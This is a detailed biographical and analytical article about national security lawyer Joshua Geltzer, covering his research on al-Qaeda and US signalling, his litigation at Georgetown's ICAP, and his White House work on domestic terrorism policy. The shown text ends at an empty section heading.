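# Joshua Geltzer: from counterterrorism research to deputy White House counsel

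## Education, career outline and research on how al-Qaeda read American policy

Joshua Geltzer is an American national security lawyer who served in the White House under Barack Obama and Joe Biden. He left his last government post, legal adviser to the National Security Council, in January 2025. Before training as a lawyer, he wrote a doctoral thesis on how al-Qaeda's followers, and people considering joining them, viewed American efforts to stop them.

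His career in outline:

- 2005: bachelor's degree in public and international affairs, Princeton University
- 2006 and 2008: master's degree in international relations, then doctorate in war studies, King's College London
- 2011: law degree, Yale Law School
- 2011–2012: law clerk to Chief Judge Alex Kozinski, US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit
- 2012–2013: law clerk to Justice Stephen Breyer, US Supreme Court
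- After the clerkships, until early 2015: counsel to the assistant attorney general for national security, Department of Justice
- February to October 2015: deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council
- 2015–2017: senior director for counterterrorism on the council's staff
- 2017–2021: founding executive director of the Institute for Constitutional Advocacy and Protection (ICAP), a litigation institute at Georgetown Law
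- January to mid-2021: special adviser on countering domestic violent extremism, White House
- Mid-2021 to October 2023: deputy homeland security adviser, White House
- October 2023 to January 2025: deputy White House counsel and legal adviser to the National Security Council
- Since 2025: partner at the law firm WilmerHale

According to the better-supported account, Geltzer spent about six months in 2021 as special adviser on domestic extremism before becoming deputy homeland security adviser. Some reference entries instead make him deputy from Inauguration Day, 20 January. WilmerHale's *Joshua A. Geltzer*, his firm's biography, lists the two posts separately, with special adviser first. Justia's *Joshua A. Geltzer*, a lawyers' directory entry that nobody seems to have updated since, still gives special adviser as his current post.

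The National Security Council (NSC) is the president's forum for deciding foreign, defence and security policy, and its White House staff coordinates the departments. Its legal adviser is the White House's senior national security lawyer and, under Biden, was also a deputy White House counsel. The homeland security adviser works in the White House, coordinating policy on terrorism and other threats inside the country, and is a different official from the Secretary of Homeland Security, who runs a department. The Justice Department's National Security Division, led by an assistant attorney general, handles terrorism, espionage and intelligence law.

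### Princeton and King's College London

Geltzer had just started at Princeton and was choosing between classics, literature and the social sciences when al-Qaeda attacked New York and Washington on 11 September 2001. The attacks gave him a "pretty firm shove" towards policy, he told Princeton Alumni Weekly in 2017, and he enrolled in the university's school of public affairs. Two courses there stayed with him. One, on law and public policy, introduced him to case law. In the other, Mickey Edwards, a former Republican congressman, taught that competing narratives drive the public debate that sets Congress's agenda. Geltzer finished at the top of his class, and his senior thesis won the school's prize for the best of the year.

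He then joined the war studies programme at King's College London on a Marshall Scholarship, which pays for Americans to study in Britain. He liked that the programme mixed disciplines and included people who had made policy. He called his dissertation *Al-Qaeda as Audience*, and Routledge published the resulting book with a 2010 copyright date.

### What signalling means

In November 2002 a missile from an American drone destroyed a jeep in the Yemeni desert and killed six suspected members of al-Qaeda, including Qaed al-Harethi, who was suspected of planning the bombing of the warship USS Cole two years earlier. President George W. Bush said of the strike, apparently often, "We're talking to them in a way they can understand." Geltzer (2010), in *US Counter-Terrorism Strategy and al-Qaeda*, begins with this remark and asks whom Bush thought he was talking to, and what he thought he had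 told them with the missile.

In this research, a signal is what a government's acts and words convey to an audience, whether or not the government meant to convey it. Geltzer distinguishes two ways a signal can fail. A person told to stop may not understand that he is supposed to stop, or he may understand and carry on anyway. A government planning a signal must therefore guess both how the audience will understand it and what the audience will then do. Geltzer admits that an outside observer has great trouble telling the two failures apart.

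Deterrence is only one effect a signal may have. The same signal may also enrage people, recruit them or go unnoticed. In its review of the book, the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, quotes the security consultant Thomas Norman. He describes deterrence as a would-be attacker weighing risk against reward and deciding that the attack is not worth it.

Public diplomacy addresses the general public of other countries and tries to reduce the grievances that feed terrorism. Geltzer is concerned with a much smaller group, terrorists and would-be terrorists, and with strategy more than grievance. Someone can hate American policy and still see no point in joining a campaign that is bound to fail, so al-Qaeda had to persuade sympathisers that it had a workable plan as well as a just complaint. Geltzer thinks Washington and the scholars had neglected the part of al-Qaeda's story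 about its plan.

### The argument of the book

Geltzer starts with what officials intended. He writes that any counter-strategy has to make the opposing strategy look futile, and he finds that the communicative side of Bush's policy had this purpose. He claims that officials knew terrorists were watching and held assumptions, some conscious and some not, about how the terrorists would react. He does not claim that terrorists were the only or main audience, or that communication was the only reason for any policy. He sorts what the administration tried to convey into ten signals.

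Geltzer then turns to how al-Qaeda interpreted American policy. The group wanted American forces out of the Arabian Peninsula. It also wanted to overthrow the existing governments of the Middle East, revive the caliphate, and change America's relations with Muslims everywhere. It pursued these aims through military, political, economic and ideological means. Much of this depended on how America reacted. An American invasion of a Muslim country would support what al-Qaeda told Muslims about America and put American soldiers within reach of its fighters. Anyone who believed in this plan would see a vigorous American response as a sign that it was working.

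Set side by side, nine of the signals and the readings that Geltzer attributes to those drawn to al-Qaeda look like this:

| What officials tried to convey | How it came across, on Geltzer's account |
|---|---|
| Taking action | Provocation works |
| A change from the past | Al-Qaeda has goaded America into a more prominent role in the Muslim world |
| Use of force | America does not care about Muslim civilian deaths |
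| Capability | Little effect on people who trusted in asymmetric tactics and in God |
| Resolve | American troops have walked into exposed deployments |
| Relentlessness | Publicity for the group |
| Intimidation of state sponsors | An assault on Islam |
| Promotion of democracy | American backing tainted local reformers |
| Visible defences at home | America is spending vast sums, as al-Qaeda hoped |

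With the tenth signal, success, officials wanted to prove that America would inevitably win, but Geltzer thinks they gave reasons to believe in al-Qaeda's campaign. He concludes that the signals ranged from wasted to harmful, and that many validated the story they were meant to discredit.

The rows contain different kinds of claims. The capability row describes a signal that did not have its intended effect, which is a much milder criticism than the one in the resolve row. The democracy row concerns damage to reformers, and its claim could be true even if no recruit ever thought about it.

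Geltzer offers eight possible sources of the misjudgement, including domestic politics, the overruling of an experienced bureaucracy, and the assumption that a government can keep its audiences apart. Bush-era talk of a "crusade" and the boast "bring them on" illustrate the last. Geltzer and Forest (2009) cite both in *Assessing the Conceptual Battlespace*, the closing chapter of Forest's *Influence Warfare* (2009), a collection on propaganda and terrorism. Speakers presumably chose such words to please Americans, but foreigners whose help the United States needed heard them too. Terrorists also have trouble keeping their audiences apart. Geltzer and Forest cite the political scientist Max Abrahms, who found that spectacular attacks, which may rally a group's supporters, often convince the population under attack that the terrorists want to destroy it, and its government then refuses to negotiate.

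### One policy worked through: visible defences

After 2001 the United States built up its defences at home and deliberately made them visible. The aim was for a would-be attacker to see the layers of security, conclude that he would probably fail, and give up.

Geltzer gives two reasons for thinking the message misfired. First, al-Qaeda's economic strategy was to make its enemy spend heavily on protecting itself, so it could see each new layer of security as a gain from the original attack. Second, according to a passage that the Cato Institute quotes, some of those drawn to al-Qaeda value martyrdom more than victory, and believe jihad carries no "obligation to produce a result" because it is between the believer and God. The prospect of failure therefore does little to discourage them. He grants that the defences may bring many practical benefits. A locked cockpit door, for example, stops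 a hijacker even if it did not deter him from trying. Geltzer objects only to the idea that the defences also send a deterrent message to people inspired by martyrdom.

The two reasons are hard to reconcile. The book starts from the view that al-Qaeda's members, or at least the crucial ones, choose terrorism as a strategy and weigh what it will achieve. A man who is indifferent to results does not fit that view, and he has no more reason to be encouraged by American overspending than to be deterred by American guards. The argument could distinguish planners, who watch the American budget, from volunteers, who seek martyrdom. But visible defences might still deter the planners, who have a limited number of trained people and would rather not waste them on an attack that fails. The phrase "those drawn to al-Qaeda" covers both groups, and the argument would be stronger if it separated them.

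Geltzer's argument about relentlessness is easier to make. Constant American talk about al-Qaeda gave a small group a stature it could not have won alone. He cites advice that Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's second-in-command, apparently gave to Osama bin Laden: "Let the Americans become your personal media agents." Geltzer therefore recommends that American officials draw less attention to their own actions, almost never name al-Qaeda, and stop using the name for a scattered collection of militant movements that have little to do with one another. He recognises that politicians benefit politically at home from naming the enemy, which is one reason to doubt that they would follow his recommendations.

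### How well the evidence supports the conclusion

The published notices were favourable. A Cato Institute review called the book careful and clinical, found no hostility to Bush in it, and recommended it as a corrective to politicians who inflate terrorism by talking about it. The reviewer was not neutral on that question, having co-edited *Terrorizing Ourselves*, a Cato book that the review commends for similar insight. Routledge's page for the book quotes Steve Coll of The New Yorker, who called it a "breath-catching take" on unexamined American signalling driven by domestic politics. Neither notice comes from an academic journal, and neither addresses the book's weak point, the difficulty of knowing what al-Qaeda perceived.

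On the American side the evidence is good, and it is hard to dispute that officials thought of force as a form of communication. Geltzer conducted more than forty interviews with administration figures, other policymakers and experts, and read them alongside speeches, press conferences and national security strategies. Some interviewees were frank. Richard Armitage, a former deputy secretary of state, told him in March 2007, "We've never understood the nature of the enemy." Officials interviewed years after a decision may give neater reasons than they had when they made it, but Bush made his remark about the Yemen strike at the time, and it supports the same conclusion.

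The interviews reveal much less about al-Qaeda's side, so Geltzer relies on the group's statements and on scholarship about its ideology and strategy. Its leaders wrote those statements as signals to recruits and donors. Bin Laden had strong reason to present any American move as confirmation of his plan. He could call an invasion proof that provocation worked, and he could have called restraint proof of weakness. The statements therefore show which interpretation al-Qaeda was offering, but not how many people accepted it or whether anyone joined because of it. Finding that out would require recruits' testimony about their motives, or recruitment figures that changed with particular policies and with nothing else. Geltzer is aware of the difficulty, and ends his chapter on al-Qaeda's world-view with the gaps in what anyone knew about the group and its sympathisers.

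Elsewhere, Geltzer and his co-author Forest make the general point that influence is a state of mind, possibly a passing one, and that people's outward behaviour need not reveal it. They propose to judge counterterrorism by looking at the long stretches between attacks and asking whether fear lasts and the public starts demanding the policies terrorists want, and whether people abroad believe that the campaign is lawful and careful of civilians. This is sensible, but if a government cannot easily measure whether its signals worked, its critics face the same difficulty.

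*Al-Qaeda and Religious Terrorism*, a study of the group's politics, independently supports one premise. It considers it highly probable that the 2001 attacks were meant to provoke an American response that would radicalise al-Qaeda's constituency, and it reports that public opinion in the Middle East, especially in Egypt, moved as the group would have wanted. This is better evidence than a leader's boast, but it concerns the general public, whereas Geltzer is concerned with the small minority who might take up arms, and a country can grow angrier at America without producing more terrorists.

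Another objection is that the signals Geltzer describes exist but matter little, because killing terrorists stops them from planning attacks, whatever their friends conclude from their deaths. The American Interest's *Ending Al Qaeda* (2011) noted that the United States had gone almost ten years without another major attack, and that some experts credited the relentless use of force, overt and covert, since the day after 11 September. Others thought the threat had been exaggerated from the start. The lack of major attacks fits both views, so it cannot show which is right. Geltzer partly concedes the point about force, since he accepts that some policies worked in the short term as practical measures but did damage later through what they conveyed. The remaining dispute is over how many attacks a strike prevented and how many recruits it produced, and his method cannot estimate either number.

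Officials came to a more hopeful view of deterrence. Keck (2011), reviewing *Counterstrike*, a book by the New York Times correspondents Eric Schmitt and Thom Shanker, reports that the Bush and Obama administrations both eventually concluded that groups like al-Qaeda can be deterred. Schmitt and Shanker drew on extensive interviews with senior officials, so their finding, like the American half of Geltzer's research, is good evidence only of what Washington believed. It need not contradict Geltzer. Norman's account of deterrence includes attackers who hold back because an attack would win no attention or would disgust their own supporters, and a policy of not naming al-Qaeda would work in the first way.

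Brahimi (2010), in *Crushed in the shadows*, traces a weakness in al-Qaeda's battle for Muslim opinion to bin Laden's decision to cede command to autonomous franchises, which carried the global campaign into local conflicts. If al-Qaeda could lose support through its own organisation, American signalling was one of several influences on its standing, and perhaps not the largest. Geltzer shows that officials acted on untested beliefs about their audience and that al-Qaeda could readily use many of their actions in its strategy. The signals plausibly did more harm than the operations did good, but the evidence does not settle the question.

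### Yale, Guantánamo and the clerkships

Geltzer was a law student by the time the book appeared. He had never planned on a legal career, but he told Princeton Alumni Weekly that the further he went into counterterrorism policy, the harder he found it to separate policy from law. He entered Yale Law School in 2008, concentrated on national security law, and became editor-in-chief of the Yale Law Journal.

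In *Of Suspension, Due Process, and Guantanamo*, Geltzer (2012) examined whether prisoners at the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay, Cuba, had a right to due process under the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking away a person's liberty without fair legal procedure. The Supreme Court had left that question open in Boumediene v. Bush (2008), when it decided that the prisoners could seek habeas corpus, the right to have a judge examine whether a detention is lawful. The federal appeals court in Washington then held that they had no right to due process because they were foreigners with neither property nor presence on American soil.

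Geltzer observed that lawyers had mostly assumed that habeas corpus and due process rights apply together or not at all, so the few cases and writings that discussed both had looked at situations where both applied or neither did. At Guantánamo after *Boumediene*, the right to habeas corpus applied, but due process rights might not. *The Post-Boumediene Paradox*, a later essay by Van Houten in the Stanford Law Review, cites Geltzer's article on the consequences that due process rights could have for prisoners' suits for damages and for criminal trials in federal court.

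Van Houten's essay also discusses a later case, Aamer v. Obama (2014), in which prisoners on hunger strike used habeas corpus to challenge the way the military force-fed them. The appeals court let them bring the claim and assumed, without deciding, that they had a constitutional right to refuse medical treatment. They did not get the order they wanted, but they were able to argue a due process claim through habeas corpus. Van Houten takes this as a sign that the two rights may be inseparable in some settings after all.

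The article came out in February 2012, while Geltzer was clerking for Kozinski, then chief judge of the federal appeals court for the western states. Later that year he began clerking for Breyer at the Supreme Court, and he then joined the Justice Department's National Security Division.

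## Obama-era posts and the Georgetown institute: the limits of executive power

American presidents have more freedom in national security than in most other fields, because judges tend to defer to them and much of the evidence is secret. Geltzer has worked on both sides of the debate over the limits of that freedom. He served in the executive branch from 2013 to 2017, then spent most of the next four years leading an institute that challenged it in court.

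### The Justice Department after Snowden

At the Justice Department, Geltzer was counsel to the assistant attorney general who ran the National Security Division. There he dealt with the aftermath of Edward Snowden's leaks. Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, had taken documents from the agency, and newspapers began publishing them in June 2013. Some described a secret programme that collected Americans' phone records in bulk. Geltzer told Princeton Alumni Weekly in 2017 that the leaks had done the country "some real harm", and that the vast majority of what came out had little to do with Snowden's "constitutional quibbles".

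The word "quibbles" understates the dispute over phone records. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that Congress had never authorised the programme, and Congress voted the next month to end it. But Geltzer was talking about all the leaked material, and Snowden could have exposed one unlawful programme while also publishing much that only helped foreign governments avoid surveillance.

### Lawyer, then policymaker, at the National Security Council

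Geltzer moved to the White House in early 2015 as deputy legal adviser to the NSC, and spent part of that year helping to lead a review of hostage policy. He already knew the NSC's legal team from working with it while at the Justice Department. In *National Security in the Modern Age*, an interview with O'Connor published in 2026, he explained that most of the team's lawyers are "on loan" from the Defense, State and Justice departments and the intelligence agencies.

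The lawyers the White House borrows from the departments know how those departments work. Borrowing them also means that almost everyone who advises a president on the limits of his power comes from the executive branch. Few questions about those limits reach a judge, so the team's advice is often the last legal check.

In October 2015 Geltzer became senior director for counterterrorism, a policy post. ISIS, a jihadist group, then held large parts of Iraq and Syria. Princeton Alumni Weekly credits him with "a role" in the strategy against it but gives no detail. The signatories' list in Koh and colleagues' *Brief of Amici Curiae Former National Security Officials in Support of Respondents* (2018), a Supreme Court filing that Geltzer later joined, shows that he shared the title with Jen Easterly, who held it until December 2016, and Luke Hartig, who held it until some point that year. These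 sources don't support treating the ISIS strategy as Geltzer's own work.

Obama tested the limits of presidential power by fighting ISIS without a new vote in Congress. His lawyers relied on a 2001 law that allowed force against those responsible for the 11 September attacks. They reasoned that the law covered ISIS because it had grown out of al-Qaeda, although the two groups had since split. Critics thought this stretched the law too far. If Geltzer advised on the question, his advice is not public.

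### A new institute at Georgetown

On 27 January 2017, a week after taking office, President Donald Trump barred citizens of seven mainly Muslim countries, including Iran, Iraq and Syria, from entering the United States for 90 days. Geltzer told Princeton Alumni Weekly that Trump had called during the campaign for things that "flew in the face of law". He took the order as a sign that such calls would not be "limited to campaign trail rhetoric", and gave this as a reason for the institute he later led.

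That institute, ICAP, opened at Georgetown's law school on 9 August 2017. Its three founders were Neal Katyal, Geltzer and Mary McCord. Katyal, the faculty director, had been acting solicitor general, the government's chief advocate before the Supreme Court. Geltzer was executive director. McCord had been acting head of the National Security Division until that spring. WTOP's *Constitutional law institute opens in Georgetown University* (2017) listed the institute's subjects as immigration, discrimination, privacy, national security and whistleblower protection. In January 2018 Georgetown Law (2018) announced that Douglas Letter, who ran the Justice Department's civil appeals, would join after four decades in the department.

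The founders wanted eight to ten lawyers, and law students to help with research and drafting. Their model was Hamdan v. Rumsfeld (2006), in which Katyal persuaded the Supreme Court that military commissions at Guantánamo had to follow the Geneva Conventions. More than 70 Georgetown students worked on that case over seven semesters, according to the ABA Journal.

Nearly all the senior staff had made their careers defending the government. When Johnson (2017), in *Lawyers Launch Initiative To Challenge Executive Power*, asked about the change of sides, Geltzer replied that he and his colleagues had "tried to articulate where the line is from the other side". He hoped this would give them credibility. The hope is reasonable, because former officials know what a serious security decision looks like and may notice when the government has not made one. But they lose access to intelligence when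 they leave, which became a weakness in the travel ban litigation.

ICAP brought its own lawsuits, represented other parties, and wrote friend-of-the-court briefs, in which people outside a case present arguments to the judges. Its lawyers also wrote for the public. On its opening day it filed a brief about Harris County, Texas, which jailed people accused of minor offences if they could not afford bail and released those who could. Geltzer was one of the lawyers who wrote the institute's *Brief of Amici Curiae Current and Former District and State's Attorneys* for prosecutors and former Justice Department officials. The dispute did not concern the president, and neither did much of ICAP's later work.

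### The travel ban: what judges should defer to

Katyal represented Hawaii in its challenge to the travel ban. Geltzer had a smaller part, as a signatory rather than a lawyer. He was one of 52 former officials who signed the brief by Harold Koh, a Yale law professor, and his colleagues. Yale's Rule of Law Clinic and three law firms, not ICAP, filed it at the Supreme Court on 30 March 2018. Geltzer had also joined the former officials' filing in the Hawaii trial court, which appears in Justia's *State of Hawaii v. Trump*.

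By then Trump had issued three versions of the ban. The signatories thought the government's reasons had changed each time:

| Version | Date | The government's reason, as the signatories summarised it |
|---|---|---|
| First | 27 January 2017 | Certain people from the seven countries were dangerous |
| Second | 6 March 2017 | Terrorists could exploit conditions in six countries to reach the United States |
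| Third | 24 September 2017 | A ban would press governments to share more information about travellers |

The administration asked the justices to defer to the president's judgement on security. The former officials had relied on such deference themselves and still supported it in appropriate cases. But they argued that judges owe deference only to an actual judgement, and that the government had not made one here.

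Koh and colleagues supported this with several facts. The security agencies had played no part in the first order, which took the president's own officials by surprise, and the later versions copied it closely. Earlier administrations had used intelligence to vet travellers individually rather than shutting out whole nationalities. After more than a year of litigation, the government had not produced one official willing to swear that security required the ban, though it had supplied sworn statements in earlier security cases, including one from James Clapper, Obama's director of national intelligence, who was now a signatory. The first order gave officials 30 days to review how the United States screened travellers. The government admitted that in the 47 days before a court stopped the review, it had done only "some work" on the opening stage.

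These points damage the first order most. Before issuing the third, the administration carried out a review and wrote a report, though it did not show the report to the justices or cite it in its brief. The signatories answered that no later process could cure the "original sin". They were also poorly placed to judge the third version. Many had seen current intelligence until a week before the first order, and some until about the time of the second, but none claimed to have seen any in September 2017. Another problem with their test is that a president could meet it by consulting his agencies properly and then banning the same countries.

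Texas Public Radio (2018) reported that more than 55 former officials from administrations of both parties supported three briefs against the ban, and called such opposition rare, if not unheard of. The Supreme Court nevertheless upheld the ban's third version 5–4 in June 2018, and the majority declined to substitute its own assessment of the threat for the president's.

### Charlottesville: who may command armed force

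Three days after ICAP opened, white nationalists held the "Unite the Right" rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, to protest the removal of a Confederate statue. Some groups came in matching uniforms and used shields, clubs and flagpoles as weapons. Separate militias patrolled the streets with rifles and claimed to be keeping the peace. One person died and others were injured. In October 2017 ICAP sued 12 organisations and 13 individuals on behalf of the city, 13 businesses, a business association and three neighbourhood associations.

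In the City of Charlottesville's *First Amended Complaint for Injunctive and Declaratory Relief*, the plaintiffs objected to people acting together as a private army. They said they were not challenging free speech or a person's right to carry a gun in self-defence. Their main authority was a clause of the Virginia constitution, dating from 1776, that puts the military under "strict subordination" to the civil power. They also relied on state laws against paramilitary training for civil disorder and against posing as police, and on the common law of public nuisance. Geltzer had wanted judges to restrain the government over the travel ban, but in this case he and his colleagues wanted them to protect its monopoly on organised force.

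The judge ruled in July on whether the complaint made out a case, assuming its facts were true (*City of Charlottesville, et al. v. Pa. Light Foot Militia, et al*, Charlottesville Circuit Court, 2018). He agreed that Virginia law did not permit private armies, and he allowed the city to proceed on every count. He rejected the plaintiffs' claim that private citizens could enforce the constitutional clause, saying that enforcement was presumptively the governor's duty. But since neither the governor nor the attorney general had acted, the city did not have to "sit idly by". He also found that 11 of the 17 private plaintiffs had not shown enough direct harm to sue.

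ICAP's own account, *City of Charlottesville v. Pennsylvania Light Foot Militia* (2019), generously describes the ruling as an important precedent that accepted the plaintiffs' legal theories. The judge rejected one of those theories and made no findings of fact, and a trial court's rulings do not bind other courts.

Three militias had already agreed in May to settle, on terms set out in the City of Charlottesville's *Consent Motion for Entry of Consent Decree* (2018). The orders permanently forbid them to return to a Charlottesville protest as an armed group of two or more people acting together. The militias admitted no liability, but a breach would be contempt of court. Rewire News Group reported that Jason Kessler, the rally's main organiser, and Redneck Revolt, an armed left-wing group, settled on 12 July. ICAP eventually counted orders against 23 defendants. The case never went to trial,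 so no court tested the claims against evidence.

Geltzer's name comes directly after McCord's among the ICAP lawyers on the complaint and the settlements. McCord led the team, and the signature pages do not show who wrote what.

### McGahn: whether a president can silence his aides

ICAP's most direct challenge to presidential power went badly. In 2019 the House Judiciary Committee, which was investigating Russian interference in the 2016 election, summoned Donald McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel. On 20 May Trump directed him not to appear. The administration claimed that a president's close advisers have absolute immunity from testifying to Congress, which would mean they did not have to appear at all. A witness who relies on executive privilege still appears but declines to answer particular questions.

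The committee sued in August. Geltzer and two ICAP colleagues represented it together with the House's general counsel, who by then was Douglas Letter, recently of ICAP. Geltzer's name is on both the House Judiciary Committee's *Brief of the Committee on the Judiciary* (2019) and its *Petition for Rehearing En Banc of the Committee on the Judiciary* (2020). The case went back and forth:

- 25 November 2019: Judge Ketanji Brown Jackson ruled for the committee. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2019), she found "no principled basis" for absolute immunity and held that it conflicted with core constitutional norms.
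- 28 February 2020: A panel of the federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the suit. As Justia's *Committee on the Judiciary v. McGahn* (2020) summarises the decision, the separation of powers and historical practice kept judges out of such a dispute between Congress and the executive.
- 7 August 2020: The full appeals court disagreed and held that the committee had standing, meaning a sufficient stake in the matter to sue.
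- 31 August 2020: The panel ruled against the committee again, this time because no statute authorised the suit.

The committee asked the full court to step in again and was still filing briefs in December 2020. By then the dispute had lasted sixteen months, according to ICAP's list of filings, *House Judiciary Committee v. McGahn*.

The panel had a serious argument for its first decision. Congress can withhold money, block nominations or impeach, and judges who settle its disputes with a president risk looking partisan. But a president who can refuse a subpoena and then claim that no court may hear the complaint has little reason to negotiate. Only Jackson ruled on the immunity claim itself, and she rejected it, but Trump still kept McGahn from testifying for the rest of his term.

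McGahn finally answered questions behind closed doors in June 2021, under a settlement that Point of Order's *House Judiciary's Terrible, Horrible, No Good, Very Bad McGahn Deal* criticized. The blog had praised the full court's ruling on standing as an important decision that could shape such disputes for years.

### Writing for the public

While working on the cases, Geltzer was also an executive editor of Just Security, an online forum on national security law, from 2017 until January 2021. His author page there lists 68 items, including a few published after he left the White House in 2025. The list also includes an essay in the Good Governance Papers, a collection from autumn 2020 on public integrity and the rule of law.

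He also wrote for Take Care, a legal blog about the Trump presidency. Trump had blocked critics from the Twitter account on which he announced official business, and in July 2019 a federal appeals court in New York held that this violated the First Amendment. Geltzer's post of 16 July, summarised on Take Care's *Joshua Geltzer* page, stressed that the court had applied the First Amendment only to Trump's use of Twitter, not to Twitter as a whole. The amendment restrains government, including a president who does public business on a private platform, but leaves private companies free to set their own rules.

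### Whether his view follows the party in office

Princeton Alumni Weekly describes Geltzer as having defended executive power under Obama. He then fought it under Trump and returned to the executive branch under Biden in January 2021. This record invites the suspicion that he objects to a strong presidency only when a Republican holds the office.

His jobs explain part of the pattern. A government lawyer's client is the government, and a lawyer who doubts a policy says so in private or resigns. But some of his conduct is hard to explain by party loyalty. He published his article on the rights of Guantánamo prisoners in 2012, when the Obama administration was holding them. He criticised Snowden in 2017, when Trump controlled the surveillance agencies. The defendants in Charlottesville included two left-wing groups. The travel ban brief set a standard that could be applied to any president,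 and its signatories included John Bellinger, who had been legal adviser to the NSC under George W. Bush.

Still, Trump was the only president whose powers Geltzer contested in court between 2013 and 2021. The McGahn case shows why this is hard to interpret. The immunity that ICAP attacked predated Trump. Bush had claimed it for his advisers, and Obama's White House claimed it in 2014 for David Simas, its political director, while Geltzer was at the Justice Department. Another office in the department wrote the supporting opinion, and nothing connects Geltzer with it. He may have thought the claim wrong in 2014 as well, but he had no way to say so publicly while he held the job.

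## Domestic terrorism and Americans held abroad: the homeland security posts

Geltzer returned to the White House in January 2021, two weeks after a crowd attacked the Capitol to stop Congress from confirming Biden's election. He first advised Liz Sherwood-Randall, the homeland security adviser, on violent extremism, then became her deputy. The deputy's work included counterterrorism, election security, migration and the release of Americans held abroad, according to *AI Policy and Hostage Recovery* (2025), a Texas National Security Review podcast interview with him.

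### A definition without a crime

Federal law sets three conditions for domestic terrorism, regardless of the attacker's ideology. The act must endanger human life and break a federal or state criminal law. It must appear intended to intimidate or coerce civilians, to influence government policy by the same means, or to affect a government's conduct through mass destruction, assassination or kidnapping. It must also occur mainly inside the United States.

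This definition does not create a general crime, so prosecutors charge domestic attackers with murder, hate crimes, or explosives and firearms offences. Foreign terrorism differs mainly because the State Department keeps a list of foreign terrorist organisations. Anyone who knowingly gives a listed group money, training or other "material support" commits a crime, and banks must freeze the group's funds. A man who sends $100 to ISIS can go to prison, but sending it to a violent neo-Nazi group in his own state is probably not a federal crime unless he knows or intends that it will pay for an attack.

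Congress has never created a list of American terrorist groups to match the one for foreign groups. The First Amendment protects the right to join political organisations, including hateful ones, and a government that could outlaw groups might outlaw its opponents. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld the ban on supporting listed foreign organisations, but said it was not suggesting that Congress could extend the ban to domestic ones.

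### Violence as the test

Geltzer defines terrorism the same way at home and abroad. He told O'Connor that people may hold any political view but may not "turn violent" with it, and that turning violent is what defines terrorism. The right response still depends on the setting. The military might have a reasonable role against a group that has seized territory abroad, but it has none against a network of people planning violence on American soil. The intelligence agencies' powers differ just as sharply between the two cases.

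He had expressed much of this view in September 2019, while at ICAP, when he testified to two House subcommittees about white supremacist violence. According to the transcript published by the House Committee on Oversight and Reform (2019), he argued that ISIS had used the internet to offer isolated people a place in a global community, and white supremacists were now doing the same. As evidence, he pointed to attackers who had cited or praised earlier ones. Brenton Tarrant, an Australian who murdered 51 people at mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, had cited Anders Breivik, who killed 77 in Norway, and Dylann Roof, who killed nine in South Carolina. The gunman who attacked a Walmart in El Paso, Texas, endorsed Tarrant. A Norwegian who then attacked a mosque near Oslo praised both Tarrant and the El Paso gunman.

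Geltzer concluded that "domestic terrorism" had become a largely outdated label, and that the government could therefore use more of the tools it had built against jihadists. None of the 68 entries on the State Department's list was a white supremacist group. He suggested examining the Nordic Resistance Movement and a British group, National Action, both of which the Trump administration had named in its 2018 counterterrorism strategy. He wanted the National Counterterrorism Center, which pools intelligence on terrorism, to analyse the threat using information that agencies already collected. He also favoured sting operations, and he urged technology companies to remove content promoting the ideology behind the violence as well as direct incitement. But he advised against a list of domestic groups, which would raise hard constitutional questions and require "potentially fraught determinations"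 about whom to include.

The comparison with ISIS fits the recent killings better than the movement's history. Kathleen Belew, a historian who testified beside Geltzer, said that American white supremacists had organised over computer networks since the early 1980s, long before ISIS existed. Designating foreign groups would do little to stop a man who reads a killer's manifesto and acts alone. Geltzer called such attackers the hardest problem in counterterrorism. He hoped that parents, teachers and neighbours would notice a change in them and know whom to tell.

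Candace Owens, a conservative commentator and the Republicans' witness, called white supremacy real but fringe, and accused Democrats of using it to frighten black voters. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, cited the country's 17,000 murders for comparison and asked how many people white nationalists had killed in the past year or two. Geltzer did not have the exact number, but he argued later in the hearing that deaths alone are a poor measure because terrorism also divides communities and provokes political backlash. This is a reason to give terrorism special attention, though it does not establish how much attention it deserves.

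### The national strategy of June 2021

On his first full day in office, Biden asked the intelligence and law enforcement agencies to assess the threat of domestic terrorism. In a summary published in March 2021, they said they expected lone attackers and small cells to carry out more violence than organisations. They judged the most lethal extremists to be those motivated by racial or ethnic hatred, who were most likely to kill civilians in large numbers, and militia members, who typically attacked police and officials.

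The administration then released the White House's *National Strategy for Countering Domestic Terrorism* (2021), the first of its kind, on 15 June. Eradicate Hate Summit's *Dr. Joshua Geltzer* (2022), a conference biography, credits him with overseeing its development. This fits the job he held at the time, but it doesn't show that he wrote the strategy, and many departments contributed. In *Remarks by Homeland Security Advisor Liz Sherwood-Randall at the University of Virginia*, Sherwood-Randall (2021) said the strategy's first guiding principle was "Start with the facts".

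The strategy has four parts:

- **Understanding the threat.** The Department of Homeland Security was to make regular use of outside researchers' work. The State Department was to assess whether more foreign groups qualified for its terrorism lists, and the Treasury was to study how extremists moved money.
- **Preventing recruitment.** The administration increased grants for local prevention and promised programmes in digital literacy. The military would warn people leaving the service that extremists might try to recruit them. The United States also endorsed the Christchurch Call, an international pledge to remove terrorist material from the internet.
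- **Disrupting attacks.** Biden requested more money for investigators, analysts and prosecutors. Officials considered changing the background questionnaires for government employees, and the Pentagon began revising its definition of prohibited extremist activity.
- **Long-term causes.** These ranged from racism and gun violence to economic hardship, political polarisation and disinformation.

Several of these measures resemble Geltzer's earlier work. He had recommended to Congress both the review of foreign groups and digital literacy. The administration wanted states to make better use of their laws against private militias, as ICAP had done in Charlottesville. It also warned that terrorists seek overreaction, a central point of his book on al-Qaeda. The State Department put the Nordic Resistance Movement on a sanctions list in June 2024, almost five years after his testimony, but did not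 add it to the list of foreign terrorist organisations.

The administration left open whether to create a federal crime of domestic terrorism, and federal law still contains none. After the El Paso shooting, some people called for a law that would treat domestic and international terrorism the same way. The White House asked the Justice Department to study whether new powers would materially improve public safety without inviting abuse, and promised to consult Congress.

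The published strategy also lacked deadlines and measures of success. *Domestic Terrorism*, an audit by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that some federal and local partners did not know which agencies were responsible for which activities. GAO recommended that Homeland Security clarify its role but reports that the department did not agree.

### Objections from two sides

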